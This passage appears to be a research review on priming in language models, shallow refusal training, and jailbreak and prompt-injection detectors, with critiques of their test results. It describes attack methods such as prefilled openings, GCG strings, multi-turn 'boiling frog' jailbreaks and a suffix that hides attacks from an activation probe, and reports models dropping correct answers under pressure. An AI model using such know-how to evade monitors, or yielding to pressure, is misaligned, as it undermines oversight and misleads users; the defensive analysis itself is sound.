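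The map may be a by-product of attention heads that record the previous token. Arditi gave each word a random list of numbers, mixed in the average of its neighbours' lists once, and recovered the grid. These heads would do roughly the same mixing, because on a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Arditi acknowledges that the argument covers only a task that copying can solve. It also doesn't explain why the map takes so long to appear.

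In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues intervened directly on the model's activations. They used two layouts, the grid and a ring of sixteen words, and prepared 200 pairs of walks that ended on the same word. They copied the model's activations at the last word of one walk into its run on the other. If the copied activations carry the layout, the model should switch to predicting neighbours from the first walk. Copying at layer 16 of 32 moved its preference 60% of the way, and copying at layer 30 moved it 99%.

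The switch extended to links that had never appeared in the receiving walk. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does more than repeat what it has read, but that inference seems too strong. The pasted activations came from a 1,400-word walk in which those links had very probably appeared many times. Copying heads could have retrieved the answer from that walk, and the paste would then have transferred it to the receiving walk.

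Their steering experiment is stronger evidence of inference. The researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over a thousand walks of each kind and added it to the activations for new ring walks. This moved the model 45% of the way towards the grid. A random direction of the same size moved it 2%, and a direction computed from shuffled labels had no effect. But the average direction had little effect on links absent from the walk, so local transitions still mattered. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate in parallel. That is plausible, though the evidence is from one 8-billion-parameter model on one artificial task.

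The balance between copying and rule-following also differs between models. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tests this with prompts for which the two give different answers. A prompt states that "small" takes the ending -il, "big" takes -or, "one" takes -um and "many" takes -nak. It includes examples such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model then has to produce the word for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size alone did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia 12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B applied the rule.

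In early saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, the closest example had the most influence on the answer. The word in the actual request overtook it at some point between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, but accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. Training a smaller model to stop attending to the copied ending did not speed this up, and the model still never produced the right form. Suppressing the copying heads is therefore unlikely to cure priming on its own, because a model also needs a way to produce the right answer.

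### Why "do not mention it" can fail

Both accounts predict problems with an obvious defence, which is to tell the model to ignore the priming concept. An instruction not to mention koalas is itself text about koalas, so it counts as evidence about the topic, and it also puts the word where copying heads can copy it. The instruction therefore has to overcome the influence the word already had plus any influence the instruction adds.

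In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The more probable the word was without the ban, the more often the ban failed. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. These results come from a corrected rerun, after errors in the study's first version.

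To see whether the ban itself had primed the word, Rana compared the word's probability with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. So the ban sometimes primes the word in this model, but in most failures it lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

The effect matters most for words that the model was unlikely to use anyway. Forbidding one of these words lowered its probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures. Some of this contrast is automatic, because a failure by definition requires the word to end up likely. Because successes were much more common, the changes nearly cancel, and forbidding an unlikely word achieved almost nothing on average. The same may be true of the long lists of forbidden topics that developers add to a model's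 instructions as a precaution.

A model told to avoid a concept can also keep it out of its answer while still representing it internally. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes while avoiding one of 17 concepts. The reported rate of forbidden words was zero, but the suppression analyses excluded answers that used them, and it is unclear whether that exclusion produced the zero. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's activations. The probes detected the forbidden concept more strongly than when the prompt had never raised it, but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it.

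The result is not very surprising, since the prompt contained the concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the same ordering for models told not to think about a word while writing something else. Neither result supports the stronger claim from human psychology that trying to suppress a thought makes it more active than dwelling on it would.

When a model was told not to mention a concept, its finished answers were slightly closer in meaning to that concept than answers to a neutral prompt were. The difference was 0.012 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

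Rana suggests describing the forbidden thing without naming it, but did not test the idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested indirect descriptions, which shifted the answers by the same 0.012. The studies used different models and measures, so this result doesn't refute Rana's suggestion, but it gives little reason to expect that the suggestion would help much.

An earlier experiment reported a larger rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and tracked the word's probability. The probability was generally highest right after the instruction. But they mainly compared it with the probability after much more filler, and any recently mentioned word would probably show the same pattern, with or without a "do not". Several of the models, including GPT-2, also hadn't been trained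 to follow instructions. The most recent model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Since a model's context includes its answer so far, the opening words influence everything after them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training, and found that much of what the training taught was how to begin an answer. The KL divergence between the models' predictions was large over the first few tokens and small after that. Even a base model tended to continue a refusal when given its opening words.

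A prime therefore only has to influence the start of an answer. Suppose a model begins with a refusal 98% of the time and with compliance the other 2%. A prime that adds 3 to the logit of the compliant opening raises its probability from 2% to 29%. If the rest of the answer follows from its opening, that shift is enough to make the model comply 29% of the time. A prefill goes further because it lets a user write the opening tokens, which is one argument for removing the feature.

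*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. The standard loss pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, $p$ may be 0.02, so $1 - p$ is 0.98. Once the answer has begun with an apology, a base model can already predict much of what comes next, so training changes those later predictions less.

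Their proof assumes that $p$ comes close to 1 later in the answer. In the Llama models they measured, $p$ rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5, which they argue is high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. So the mechanism probably contributes to shallow training, but it seems too weak to explain all of it.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage could turn the rest of an answer harmful even when it was placed well into a refusal. Training a model to refuse for longer would not fix this, because the model also has to learn to recover from harmful text at any point. They trained models to make such recoveries, which made the models more robust to these insertions.

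Other work since 2024 has made safety training affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely training makes each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with the new one. This means a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely with the new method, compared with 27 times for the baseline. Models trained with the new method also resisted prefilled openings better. Even the baseline made unsafe tokens less likely at these later positions, so its effect on these models was not literally just "a few tokens deep".

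*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the request in writing and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack, but overwriting the decision could still make the reply either safer or less safe. Training also made the reply itself harder to attack, so an attacker gains less than before, but the decision remains an obvious target.

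Models also seem to retain information about harm that their output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through an answer, the activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless content, however long the answer already is. A simple classifier can detect the difference there, although the answer's own tokens reveal much less.

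## Can a single input be recognised as a prime?

A developer can use a detector, a separate program or model that flags suspect inputs, to try to stop a prime before the model answers. The simplest detectors check one input at a time, without the conversation history.

Whether a sentence is a prime depends on the request that comes with it. "He likes koalas" is irrelevant to a question about a man's job but useful for a question about which zoo he should visit. Testing every request against a control prompt without the suspected prime would at least double the computation, and someone would have to guess which sentence to leave out. Detectors therefore rely on signs that are easier to check and often accompany an attack, such as strange wording or an instruction in the middle of a document. A plain, hand-written prime may show none of these signs, and most test sets contain few or no such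 primes.

### Strange wording

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text into one score, which is higher for stranger text:

$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the earlier ones. If each token in a fluent sentence has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If a search algorithm has assembled a string whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks any input whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It needs only one pass of a language model over the text.

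The perplexity filter dates from 2023, when a major concern was GCG, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an early measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Ordinary text around such a string can hide it, because perplexity averages over the whole prompt. If a prompt has 80 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and 20 with a probability of 0.001 each, its perplexity is only about 25. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a version of the filter that scores the text in chunks, and a chunk of only the unlikely tokens would still score 1,000.

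Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared these strings with natural prompts in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. For each natural prompt, they used GCG to find a string that led the model to similar continuations. In the two models whose training data they could inspect, the strings relied more on tokens that were rare in that data. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a few of the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, and these distinguished the strings from the natural prompts with high accuracy in models from several families.

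Since the two prompts in each pair had similar effects on the output, the classifiers must have detected how the prompts were written rather than what they did. A fluent prime is written like the natural prompt in the pair, so it should lack the signature of optimised prompts. As a baseline, Melamed and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts, and its accuracy was close to chance. This doesn't rule out detecting natural primes from activations, because neither group was chosen for its priming effect, but it does show that the signature of optimised prompts doesn't help find them.

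Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Many were long role-play scripts. Across six open models and five thresholds, the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including 346 in which the model complied. The records repeat the same 100 prompts, so the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. A different threshold would not help much, because the jailbreaks scored no higher than ordinary text. The filter's inventors had warned that it would miss hand-written prompts.

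Optimised prompts that are readable can also evade perplexity filters. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a perplexity filter for Llama 2 caught 98.6% of GCG attacks but none of 300 attacks from AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that produces readable text. A perplexity filter takes so little compute that it is worth running against crude machine-made strings, but it offers almost no protection against plain sentences.

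### Distance from a clean version

Fluent text can still change the meaning of the document around it. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, try to measure that change by comparing a suspect text $x'$ with a clean version $x$:

$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x') \rVert}$

The function $f$ turns a text into an embedding, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Drift is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

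The test data came from a public contest in prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in outside text that a model will read, in this case an email. GPT-3.5 rewrote each email to remove the attack and keep the rest. The researchers then trained four encoders, the models that produce the embeddings, to place attacks far from their clean versions and pairs of clean emails close together. They used software to fit two bell curves to the drift scores and set a threshold between them.

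On 51,603 pairs, half of which contained an attack, the version based on Mistral 7B flagged 94.5% of the attacks and 2.3% of the clean pairs. The version based on Llama 3 flagged 94.8% and 5.5% respectively, although the researchers had aimed for a false-positive rate of no more than 3%. All these rates are approximate; for example, the accuracy given for the Mistral version implies a false-positive rate above 3%.

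The method's main weakness is that it needs a clean version of the suspect email, which normally isn't available. Another model has to write one, and that model must do most of the detection in order to remove the attack. If it misses a prime, both versions contain the prime and the drift between them is close to zero. The results therefore show how an encoder performs when paired with a rewriter that had been told there was something to remove.

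The test also made the task easier in other ways. The software is designed to flag about half of all inputs, which suits a test set that is half attacks but would not suit a real inbox. A language model generated the clean pairs, so the encoders may partly have learned to distinguish human writing from a model's. Despite the name "zero-shot", which usually means no training on the task, the encoders were trained on attacks from the same collection.

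People wrote the attacks for this contest, so the data are closer to low-complexity text than GCG strings are. But most of the attacks were overt, with fake system messages, scrambled characters or commands to send mail. The Mistral version detected 98.1% of the attacks that manipulated encoding and 90.8% of the attacks that redirected the assistant's task, one of which posed as a newsletter. This suggests attacks are harder to detect when they look more like normal mail. A stray mention of koalas would probably be even harder to detect, because it changes the meaning of an email less than a harmless new paragraph about a meeting does.

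### Hesitation at the start of the answer

Candogan and colleagues look at the model's answer instead of the input. When a request is harmless, the model usually gives most of its probability to one or two opening tokens. After a jailbreak, it spreads the probability over more tokens. One likely reason is that the attack brings the model close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where both kinds of opening are plausible.

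To detect this, the researchers record the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer. They feed these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. A developer who runs the model can use this method whether or not users can see the probabilities. On Llama 2, the method took 0.23 seconds per prompt, compared with about 20 seconds for a defence that answers ten altered copies of each prompt.

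The attacks came from GCG, AutoDAN and two methods that produce more natural text. In PAIR, a second language model revises a prompt until it works, while PAP rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language. The percentages below are the shares that the detector flagged:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.8% | 100% | not tested | not tested | 0.04% |
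| Vicuna | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.3% | not tested | 71.0% | not tested | 13.3% |

GPT-4o mini returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so the detector used 25 positions for that model. The near-perfect results for Llama 2 cover only GCG and AutoDAN. Detection was clearly worse on the more natural attacks, and the PAP figure is based on only 25 prompts. None of the four sets is a collection of hand-written primes, and all of these models are now old.

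The harmless inputs were ordinary instructions and factual questions, which leave a model little uncertainty about how to respond. A legitimate question about the lethal dose of a medicine might produce the same spread of probabilities as an attack. A fair test would include many such questions, along with harmful requests without an attack.

This method will probably also miss some primes even if it works as intended. A flattering phrase on a product page may shift a shopping assistant from one acceptable answer to another without bringing it close to a refusal. The classifier also receives only the sizes of the probabilities, not the tokens they belong to, so a prime that replaced a confident refusal with an equally confident agreement could leave the pattern unchanged. The attacks in the test evidently did not have this effect.

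### Changes in activations

A detector can also use the model's internal activations. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activations at the last token, first with the user's task alone and then with the task and an outside document. A linear classifier learned to detect from the difference between the two whether the document contained a planted instruction. The method needs two passes through the model but no generated text.

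The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC was at least 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. On a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, some of them subtly phrased, its AUC was 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it.

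The test most relevant to priming, one of the smaller ones, compared attacked documents containing a direct instruction to answer a question with clean documents that had the same question worked naturally into the text. The classifier separated them almost perfectly at one layer (0.997). A defence against planted instructions should make this distinction, but a plain prime is natural text without an instruction, so this detector would probably miss it. A related detector based on the same activations scored attacks similarly whether or not the model had obeyed them, so it was measuring the presence of an instruction rather than its influence.

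Later tests show how easily a classifier of this general kind can learn the wrong thing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that read a model's activations as it works with simulated bank accounts, email and other applications. The probes had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test. But a classifier given only seven numbers about position and length had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on familiar applications, because the attacks arrived at predictable moments and made the text longer.

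Kale and Vishwanath then added the controls that the standard test lacked. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also tried harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Adding clean runs and look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced false alarms. The figures are medians over six open models, for applications that the probes had seen in training:

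| Input | Standard probe flags | Probe trained with controls flags |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% |

In new applications, the improved probe flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks at its default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Of the inputs in the study, these attacks are the most like a fluent, hand-written prime, although each is still an open request to do something for the attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to the position problem because it compares activations within the same conversation.

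For priming, detecting whether an input influenced the model would be more useful than detecting whether it contains instructions. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on 2,000 attacks per model and scored them separately on attacks the model obeyed and attacks it ignored. On Qwen3.6 35B, a probe trained to detect the presence of an injection had an AUC of 0.898 for ignored attacks but only 0.637 for obeyed ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, did better on obeyed attacks (0.949) than on ignored ones (0.691). Both patterns also appeared in Gemma 4.

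The obeyed and ignored attacks were different texts, so wording could explain some of this gap. The researchers had also strengthened some of the attacks until they worked, including 234 of the 569 that Gemma obeyed. But on Qwen they had strengthened only 53 of 800, so strengthening can't be the main explanation there. Attention seems the more promising signal for priming, but these attacks were again instructions, and a prime might influence the answer without drawing attention away from the request.

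Activation detectors have an advantage over classifiers that read only text. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.993 for an activation probe and 0.709 for a text classifier on a set with difficult harmless examples. An attacker with full access to the model then used GCG to search for a suffix that hid attacks from the probe. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 47.5%. Someone writing a prime by hand does not have such a search. The suffix hardly affected the text classifier, and a perplexity filter might well catch it, so there is a case for running several detectors together.

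### When primes are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 inputs are primes, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

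The same calculation puts the earlier results in perspective. With 100 primes in every million inputs, no detector can raise more than 100 true alarms, but the number of false ones varies widely:

| Detector | Harmless inputs flagged in testing | False alarms per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Llama 2 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| Embedding drift, Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| First output tokens, Llama 2 | 0.04% | 400 |
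| First output tokens, Vicuna | 11.8% | 118,000 |

The figure of 400 comes from one false alarm among 2,400 harmless inputs, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless inputs and get no false alarms.

Catching 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate is also optimistic for many real detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen text classifiers at that false-positive rate. On the simulated applications that Kale and Vishwanath used, the best caught 82.2% of attacks and the worst 0.5%. One classifier, PIGuard, caught 95.1% on a benchmark that overlapped with its training data but only 2.1% on these applications. At its default threshold, it also flagged a message confirming a password change. Attacks that merely asked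 for an unrelated task got past every method that had not been trained on similar inputs. This is discouraging for detecting primes, because a prime doesn't have to ask for anything.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, the estimate was about 250 false alarms for every true one.

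A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers a second check. If a second detector had the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, the original example would leave 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with excellent scores on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related topics. A second detector trained on similar data would probably flag many of the same texts.

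Second checks also take time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much for a million pieces of text, 1% of them attacks, at one second per check. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. The probe trained with controls would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. If only 100 of the million inputs were primes, nearly all of that time would be spent on harmless text.

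## What does tracking embeddings over time reveal?

A detector that checks one message at a time can miss a change that builds up over several. A user might start with the history of an industry, move on to its accidents and end with how to cause one, and each question would look like a natural follow-up to the one before. Developers can measure this kind of change by comparing embeddings from turn to turn within a conversation, or from week to week across all the messages a service receives.

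Neither comparison measures priming directly. The embedding of a message mostly reflects its subject, which often changes in harmless conversations and may stay the same when a prime is introduced. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks spread over several turns, or from users who press a model to change its answer.

### Three kinds of drift

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, define three measures of drift within a conversation. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the user's message at turn $t$, and let $c_t$ be the embedding of the whole conversation up to and including that message. Then:

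$D_{\text{prompt-to-prompt}}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_{t-1}, e_t)$

$D_{\text{context-to-prompt}}(t) = 1 - \cos(c_{t-1}, e_t)$

$D_{\text{cumulative}}(t) = \sum_{s=2}^{t} D_{\text{prompt-to-prompt}}(s)$

Prompt-to-prompt drift is the cosine distance between a message and the one before it. Context-to-prompt drift compares the message with the earlier conversation as a whole, and cumulative drift adds up the prompt-to-prompt distances so far.

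Suppose that each new message rotates the embedding by 15° in the same direction:

| Rotations so far | Angle from first message | Latest step | Cumulative drift | Distance from first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.034 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 60° | 0.034 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 90° | 0.034 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A monitor that flags any step larger than 0.1 would flag nothing, even though the last message is at right angles to the first. Context-to-prompt drift is somewhat better at detecting the change. If the embedding of the earlier conversation points in the average direction of its messages, the last message is 52.5° away from it, a distance of 0.39.

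Cumulative drift is a poor measure of how far a conversation has moved. It reaches only 0.20 in the example, and it would be 0.10 if the user reached the same place in twelve rotations of 7.5°, because the cosine distance of a small rotation shrinks with the square of the angle. Cumulative drift can also be high when a conversation ends where it began. For example, a user who alternates between two subjects 60° apart returns to the first after six steps with a cumulative drift of 3.

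A monitor could avoid both problems by comparing each message with the first one. But this would also flag a conversation that moves from holiday plans to insurance, so distance from the first message can't identify an attack by itself.

### When models abandon a correct answer

Li and colleagues used the three measures to study when a model abandons a correct answer. Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered questions in 39 subjects and then received up to eight follow-ups designed to make them change their answers. Some follow-ups asked whether the model was sure, some claimed expert knowledge, and others proposed a specific wrong answer. The researchers kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct and recorded the turn at which the model first answered incorrectly.

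Some models never gave in, so an average time to failure would leave out the most robust cases. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include them. Its central quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the probability of failing at turn $t$ after getting through all the earlier turns. The probability of still being correct after turn $t$ is:

$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} (1 - h(u))$

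With a constant hazard of 10%, for example, a model has a 43% chance of getting through all eight turns.

The researchers then estimated how the hazard changes with drift. In a Cox model, the hazard is a baseline multiplied by $e^{\beta x}$, where $x$ is a feature such as prompt-to-prompt drift and $\beta$ is its estimated effect. The hazard ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is the factor that multiplies the hazard when the feature increases by one unit. For prompt-to-prompt drift in GPT-4o, it was about 4.7. If one unit is a cosine distance of 1, as the formulas imply, a step of 0.034 would raise the hazard by only about 5%.

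Cumulative drift had the opposite effect. In a second type of statistical model, which estimates how much each feature lengthens or shortens the time to failure, cumulative drift multiplied that time by 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes in meaning destabilise language models, while gradual change protects them.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. The follow-ups came from eight fixed templates in which only the suggested wrong answer varied, so the drift between two follow-ups depends mainly on which templates they came from. If a jump in meaning often coincides with a persuasive template, the persuasion could be causing the failure rather than the jump. Varying the persuasive content and the size of the jump separately would show which one causes the failure.

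The protective effect of cumulative drift may also reflect which conversations last. If drift is totaled up to the point of failure, longer conversations accumulate more of it because they have more turns. Comparing conversations at the same turn fixes this, but those with high earlier drift have already survived several large changes, perhaps because the model knows the subject well. In the raw figures, high drift goes with earlier failure. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift lasted a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. A feature can be associated with higher risk overall and lower risk once other features are held constant, but these results give no reason to be reassured when an attacker moves slowly.

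The researchers also built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns, $1 - S(t+2)/S(t)$, and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. On 140 held-out conversations, it warned of 76% of failures, typically two turns ahead, which might leave time to repeat the model's instructions. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations without a failure. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of failures and raised an alert in 32% of the conversations without one.

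The better monitor also used the question's subject and difficulty and the model's identity, so we can't attribute its performance to drift alone. Every conversation in the test put the model under pressure, so the 19% false-positive rate is for conversations in which the pressure failed. We can infer little from it about ordinary chats.

### Detectors with a memory

A detector can also learn from examples to recognize suspicious sequences of messages. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the conversation from turn to turn. The researchers work for Highflame, which sells AI security products.

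A language model called BERT first turns each user message into an embedding, giving more weight to words that matter for safety. The network then updates its memory, a list of 2,048 numbers:

$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed replacement that takes the new message into account, and $z_t$ sets how much of each number to replace. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying separately for each number in the list. Suppose one number tracks suspicion and starts at 0, the proposed value is 1 for each mildly suspicious message, and $z$ is 0.3. Over four such messages, the number rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would raise an alarm at the fourth message, although no message would have triggered it alone. The classifier also receives the embedding of the latest message directly,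 so it can catch a blatant request at once.

The test set had 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 28 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the two next-best detectors. It raised its alarms after 4.2 turns on average, and the median attack lasted seven turns. It needed only 19 milliseconds to process each turn.

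It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the memory. DeepContext also won, by 0.98 to 0.88, on a test of single messages, which have no earlier conversation to remember. Its training data included other samples from some of the collections used in the test, which may have helped too. A version with the same encoder and training data but no recurrent network would have been a fairer comparison than other companies' detectors.

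The results show that giving a detector more text does not by itself improve detection. Albrethsen and colleagues tested four language models as detectors, giving them either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. Three did better with the shorter version, and the fourth did equally well with both. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an F1 score of 0.51 with five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation.

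*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly isolates the effect of combining turns. Its detector, built at the security company Zscaler, first encodes each turn separately. A second, smaller network then compares the turn summaries with one another (self-attention) and with individual words within any turn (cross-attention). For 24 turns of 256 tokens, encoding the turns separately rather than as one text reduces the comparisons between tokens in each layer from about 38 million to about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively little.

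The researchers removed parts of the second network and tested each version on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks:

| Method of combining turns | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Comparison with individual words only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Comparison between turns only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Both comparisons | 92.1% | 2.8% |

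All four versions use the same kind of turn encoder, so the gain over averaging comes from how the detector combines the turns. Most of the extra detections come from comparing turns with one another, while access to individual words mainly reduces false alarms. However, averaging is a weak baseline because several harmless turns can hide one harmful turn. A stronger baseline would score each conversation by its most suspicious turn. Comparing the network with that baseline would show whether it recognises a gradual change or just finds the worst message.

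For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues had trained their detector on 98,626 conversations with similar kinds of attack, while Claude had no such training.

The trained detector gave far more weight to late user messages in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations. That suits attacks that build towards a harmful request, but it could make the detector worse at catching a prime near the beginning. The detector also keeps only the last 24 turns, so an earlier prime drops out of its input, even if it is still in the context of the model under attack.

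Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe a much simpler design for software that directs requests to different models. The operator supplies examples of jailbreak messages $J$ and harmless messages $B$, and the software scores each new message $m$ by its similarity to the nearest example of each kind:

$\delta(m) = \max_{j \in J} \text{sim}(m, j) - \max_{b \in B} \text{sim}(m, b)$

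A message with a similarity of 0.62 to the nearest jailbreak and 0.48 to the nearest harmless example scores 0.14. The software takes the highest score of any user message in the conversation and raises an alarm if it reaches 0.10.

Liu and colleagues intend this rule for "boiling frog" attacks, in which each message may score below the threshold. But the rule gives a conversation the score of its highest-scoring message, so if every message scores 0.08, the conversation never reaches the 0.10 threshold, however long it is. The rule usefully keeps the score of an earlier suspicious message, but it doesn't add up weak evidence as a recurrent network can. For gradual attacks, it is best regarded as a proposal.

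Taking a maximum also produces more false alarms in long conversations. If each harmless message independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless conversation with 20 messages has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm.

### When history helps and when it hurts

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested whether conversation history helps detection by giving the same detector either the user's latest message or all the user's messages so far. They trained an encoder to move the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts apart, grouped each kind into clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The detector compares a new text's distance to the nearest harmful prototype with its distance to the nearest harmless one. A conversation is flagged if any turn triggers an alarm.

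With only the latest message, the detector flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. With the conversation history, it flagged 22% and missed 4.2%. Using the history reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone could not have done.

The attacks in this test were unusual, though, because they replaced words according to a code and spread the instructions over several turns. A single message therefore often made little sense without the earlier ones. Conversation history might help less with a plain-language prime, which doesn't need decoding.

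Part of the gain may also come from the threshold, which the researchers chose using complete prompts. Accumulated messages resemble a complete prompt more closely than a fragment does. An ordinary classifier with the same embeddings and a threshold chosen in the same way flagged every conversation in both conditions. Repeated checks increased false positives even when each check included the context. The prototype detector's false-positive rate was 11% when it checked each complete prompt once, and twice that when it checked the growing history at every turn.

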